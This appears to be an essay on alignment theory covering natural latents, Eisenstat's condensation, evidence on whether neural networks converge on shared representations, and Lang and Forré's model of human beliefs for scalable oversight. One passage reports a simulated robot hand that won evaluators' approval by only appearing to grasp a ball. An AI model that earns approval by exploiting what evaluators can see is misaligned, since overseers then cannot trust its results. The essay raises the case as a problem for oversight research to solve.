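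The proof that no weaker condition is enough relies on Tom being free to choose a trivial latent variable, such as X₁ itself. This choice satisfies mediation, because someone who knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. If Λ is to be a function of whatever variable Tom uses, it must be a function of X₁. Tom could also have used X₂, so Λ must be a function of X₂ too. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

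So if Priya and Tom each have a natural latent over the same data, each latent determines the other. The latents may have different names and definitions, but they carry the same information.

The theorem also allows for small errors. In an example from the paper, Carol has a coin with an unknown bias, and any bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same majority. On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bit of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bit of uncertainty about the majority, or twice as much.

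De Blanc's agent might be able to use this. In a gas at equilibrium, any moderately large portion is enough to estimate the temperature, and distant portions are nearly independent given the temperature, so temperature is an approximate natural latent. A successor theory that makes the same predictions about two such portions, and explains what links them, must contain something that determines the temperature, even if it doesn't include atoms. An agent that defined its goal by what the portions have in common would have had less trouble carrying it over to the new theory than one that defined its goal by the movement of atoms.

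### Anna's mood

Whether a mental state is a natural latent depends on how much data each piece contains. Suppose Anna's mood for the day is good or bad with equal probability. Each time she answers a prompt on her phone about how she feels, her answer matches her mood with probability 0.7, regardless of her earlier answers.

If X₁ and X₂ are each a single answer, her mood satisfies mediation, because nothing else links them. But it fails redundancy badly, because one answer only reduces the uncertainty about her mood from 1 bit to H(0.3) = 0.88 bit. Tom could use the first answer as his latent variable, and nobody could reliably recover her mood from it.

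Now let X₁ be 101 answers from the morning and X₂ be 101 from the evening. The majority of either batch gives the wrong mood on only about one day in 77,000, and a batch leaves less than 0.0002 bit of uncertainty about her mood on average. Her mood is now nearly a natural latent. Tom might explain the agreement between morning and evening by a hormone, or by a list of everything that happened to her at breakfast. If his variable accounts for all of that agreement, it also determines her mood almost exactly.

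Tiredness can spoil this. Suppose that half of Anna's nights are bad and that a bad night affects her answers all day:

| | Says she feels good when rested | Says she feels good when tired |
|---|---|---|
| Good mood | 80% | 60% |
| Bad mood | 40% | 20% |

Her answers still match her mood 70% of the time overall, and either batch is usually enough to infer her mood. But on a day when she is in a good mood, about 81 cheerful answers in the morning suggest that she slept well, and so predict about 81 in the evening, while about 61 in the morning predict about 61. Her mood no longer explains all of the correlation between the batches, so it fails mediation and isn't a natural latent.

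Tom's variable would still roughly determine her mood, because this half of the proof requires only redundancy of Λ. But Priya loses the guarantee that mood roughly determines Tom's variable. If Tom tracks her tiredness, which is also fairly easy to infer from either batch, he can learn nothing about it from her mood. Mood and tiredness together would be close to a natural latent. If a bad night lowered her answers by as much as a bad mood does, even redundancy would fail, because a middling batch could come from a good mood after a bad night or a bad mood after a good night.

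### What the theorem leaves open

Priya and Tom have to agree on how to divide the data before the theorem applies. If they split each day into morning and evening, the halves share Anna's mood that day. If they split the data into January and February, her daily moods average out, and the two months share her general temperament. Both are good variables, but if one modeller splits each day and the other splits by month, they may not find the same one. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the modellers can agree on a division, but the theorem doesn't determine which one they should choose.

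A natural latent also may not exist. An exact one exists only if some fact can be determined from either piece of data alone, and the pieces are independent once that fact is known. Anna's two single answers can occur in any combination, so they share no such fact except a trivial one. But they aren't independent, because they match 58% of the time, so no exact natural latent links them. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to be approximate in most interesting cases.

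The requirement of equal predictions is more restrictive for a helper than it looks, because the pointers problem is most serious when the AI's model is better than the person's, and the two will then disagree about a great deal. The theorem can still apply, since it only requires them to agree about X₁ and X₂. For example, Anna and an AI might make the same predictions about how people answer questions about their moods, and disagree about everything else. But the theorem doesn't cover noises in the attic, because Anna expects her grandmother's ghost to make them and the AI doesn't.

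Even where it applies, the theorem shows only that a translation exists, not what it is. Someone still has to find which of the AI's variables corresponds to the word "mood". A natural latent with several parts can also be described in several ways. If pleasantness and arousal together form a natural latent over two large questionnaires, then so do energy and tension. The theorem guarantees that either pair translates, so it can't settle the psychologists' dispute about which pair to use.

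Nothing guarantees that people care about natural latents, either. Natural latents are variables that leave plenty of evidence in more than one place, but people often care most about a single fact that left very little. Wentworth, for example, mentions hoping that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily. That hope makes sense even if the person left no trace and no two pieces of data reveal whether it has come true.

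### Sorting the data into notebooks

As the example of mood and tiredness showed, a single shared variable can be awkward when several things link the data. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) allows for many latent variables, each linking its own subset of the data. Demski explains it in a review, *Condensation*, by imagining an information desk where clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it is relevant to. A visitor asks all their questions together, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The system is judged only by how much text the clerk has to carry, and less is better.

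Suppose a full account of Anna's Saturday takes 10 bits, a full account of her Sunday also takes 10, and the two share 1 bit, her mood that weekend. A visitor may ask about either day or both.

| Notebooks | Saturday only | Sunday only | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| One for each day | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Mood, rest of Saturday, rest of Sunday | 10 | 10 | 19 |
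| Least possible | 10 | 10 | 19 |

Ordinary data compression minimizes only the total, so the first arrangement would be good enough. Condensation scores an arrangement on every possible set of questions, and only the third arrangement reaches the minimum for all of them. In *condensation and relevance*, Demski says the benefit is that you can answer typical questions by looking up a small part of the information.

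In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables and their lengths are entropies. The clerk may use a general notebook to shorten a more specific one, so the score is the sum of each variable's entropy given the more general variables above it. Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect if this score equals the joint entropy of the answers for every set of questions. According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, if two condensations of the same data are both perfect, then any variable in one, together with all the more general variables above it, determines the matching set of variables in the other, and vice versa. When the scores are only nearly perfect, information can leak into neighbouring variables, and Eisenstat's more general theorem limits how much.

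The same post shows that natural latents are a special case of condensation, with one shared variable and no other variables between it and the individual pieces of data. Condensation can also represent structure at several levels. The post gives an example of 36 points on a plane, in four clusters that form two groups. A good condensation has variables for each cluster's centre, each group's centre and the shape that all the clusters share. For Anna, there could be a variable for each day's mood, one for a bad week at work and one for her temperament, so Priya and Tom would no longer have to choose between splitting by day and splitting by month.

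However, a perfect condensation requires that each piece of data be enough on its own to work out every variable that contributes to it. This is redundancy again, so noisy single answers cause the same trouble as before. The theory also starts from a given list of questions. Demski notes that Eisenstat avoids calling these "observations", because dividing what we observe into variables already imposes a way of seeing it. Demski prefers to think of them as questions that somebody wants to answer, so choosing variables becomes choosing questions. That may be an improvement for a helper, who can at least ask Anna what she wants to know, but two modellers with different interests are not guaranteed to arrive at the same concepts.

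### Do different minds converge in practice?

The theorems give conditions under which variables must translate. Wentworth and Lorell think that variables very often do translate in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have already narrowed down the possible meanings in much the same way as the adults who taught them. Researchers find what look like human concepts inside neural networks, and engineers can sometimes merge two networks into one that works.

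They also cite the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024), which is that networks with different designs and training data are converging on a shared representation of the world. Huh's team compared which items different networks represent as most alike. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely it matched networks trained on images. But the match was weak even for the best models, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

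In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić argued that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have no more in common. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

Even that agreement is weaker evidence of shared variables than it seems, because rotating a map of moods leaves every distance on it unchanged. A network that uses pleasantness and arousal would therefore agree perfectly about neighbours with one that uses energy and tension. Similarly, Leask and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes split a single network's activity into different features. Much of the evidence also compares networks trained on text and pictures that people made, so the networks may agree more because they share our records of the world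 than because any mind would arrive at the same concepts. This matters less for a helper that has to understand people than for a claim about all possible minds. But the evidence offers little reassurance about concepts an AI might develop beyond anything people have written.

### Working from a partial model of the person

A helper may not need a full translation if it knows enough about what the person believes. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it seemed from their angle to be holding the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests treating the approval as feedback on what the evaluators believed they saw. The system would then learn that they want it to grasp the ball.

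In their human belief model, a person judges outcomes by a set of features. Each feature i has a true strength λᵢ in an outcome and a strength εᵢ that the person believes it has, and the person values each unit of the feature at Rᵢ. Then

true value = Σ λᵢRᵢ and the person's score = Σ εᵢRᵢ.

If the modeller knows the λs and the εs, the only unknowns are the Rs, and the scores are equations for them.

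In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person evaluates computer code with four features: security holes, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose she values these at −5, −3, 1 and 2 (the paper doesn't specify the numbers). If she misses the security hole in a valid program, she scores it 2, although its true value to her is −3. If she notices no security hole in any of the programs she sees, her scores can be used to work out how she values the other three features, but not how she values security holes. A system could infer that she likes security holes, and this would be consistent with her feedback.

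She then sees another valid program with a security hole, but this time she notices the hole and scores the program −3. Since validity is worth 2, a security hole must be worth −5. The system can now calculate that the earlier program was also worth −3 to her, although she scored it 2 and still hasn't noticed anything wrong. Her mistake does no lasting harm here, as long as the system has identified it and has data from another program where she judged the same feature correctly.

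In general, the remaining ambiguity consists of every change to the Rs that would leave all the person's scores the same but alter the true value of some possible outcome. There is no ambiguity if the true features of every possible outcome can be built up by adding and subtracting multiples of the feature strengths that the person believed were present in what she judged. Assumptions about the person can also fill gaps. For example, Alice's opinions of three children's stories aren't enough to determine her tastes in four features, but they become enough if the modeller makes the structural assumption that a child who likes scary stories dislikes moral lessons to the same degree. If Alice likes both, the answer will be wrong.

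So far the modeller has had to know the person's features exactly. Lang and Forré regard this as unrealistic, so they look for a model that covers the true one. One model covers another if every set of values the second allows has a counterpart in the first that gives the same scores and the same true values. If a covering model leaves no ambiguity, the modeller can use it to infer what the person wants without knowing which features the person uses.

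For example, suppose Ruth judges hot drinks by how comforting they are, and comfort for her is twice the warmth plus the sweetness. A modeller who has never heard of comfort can use warmth and sweetness as separate features. If a unit of comfort is worth 3 to her, he can get the same results by valuing warmth at 6 and sweetness at 3. His model covers hers, and also covers that of someone who cares only about sweetness. But it needs more data. A modeller who used comfort could work out its value from how much Ruth values one drink, while he needs two drinks with different proportions of warmth and sweetness. In general, a covering model is at least as ambiguous as the one it covers.

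The translation also has to preserve the modeller's account of Ruth's beliefs. If she thinks any drink in a red mug is comforting, however cold and bitter, her scores will depend on the mug, and a model with only warmth and sweetness as variables can't reproduce them.

A model can also represent a person's variables too easily to be useful. A single feature called "goodness" can represent anyone's values and scores if the modeller fills in how good each outcome is and how good the person thinks it is. But the modeller must then already know everything the model was meant to infer. The feature fits perfectly but is useless, like the catch-all variable "whatever state makes her choose as she does".

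Lang and Forré propose taking the features from the internal activity of large AI models, which may contain enough concepts to cover a person's. They prove that a model of a person covers the true one if a single linear translation turns the model's features into the person's features and the model's version of the person's beliefs into their actual beliefs. Researchers already use sparse autoencoders to attempt such a translation into features that people can understand. The proposal is preliminary, and a modeller can't directly check whether his features cover Anna's without knowing hers. He can test whether they predict her scores on new cases, which would reveal a missing feature for a red mug but not one for a security hole that she never notices.

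The framework also assumes that each feature has a true strength in every outcome. This is reasonable for warmth and security holes, but somebody has to decide what the true strength would be for the peace of a grandmother's ghost. The modeller could set it to zero in every outcome, which would give Anna's wish no weight, or set it by how well someone tends the grave, which would lead the AI to tend the grave. Anna's scores fit both choices as long as she keeps believing in the ghost.
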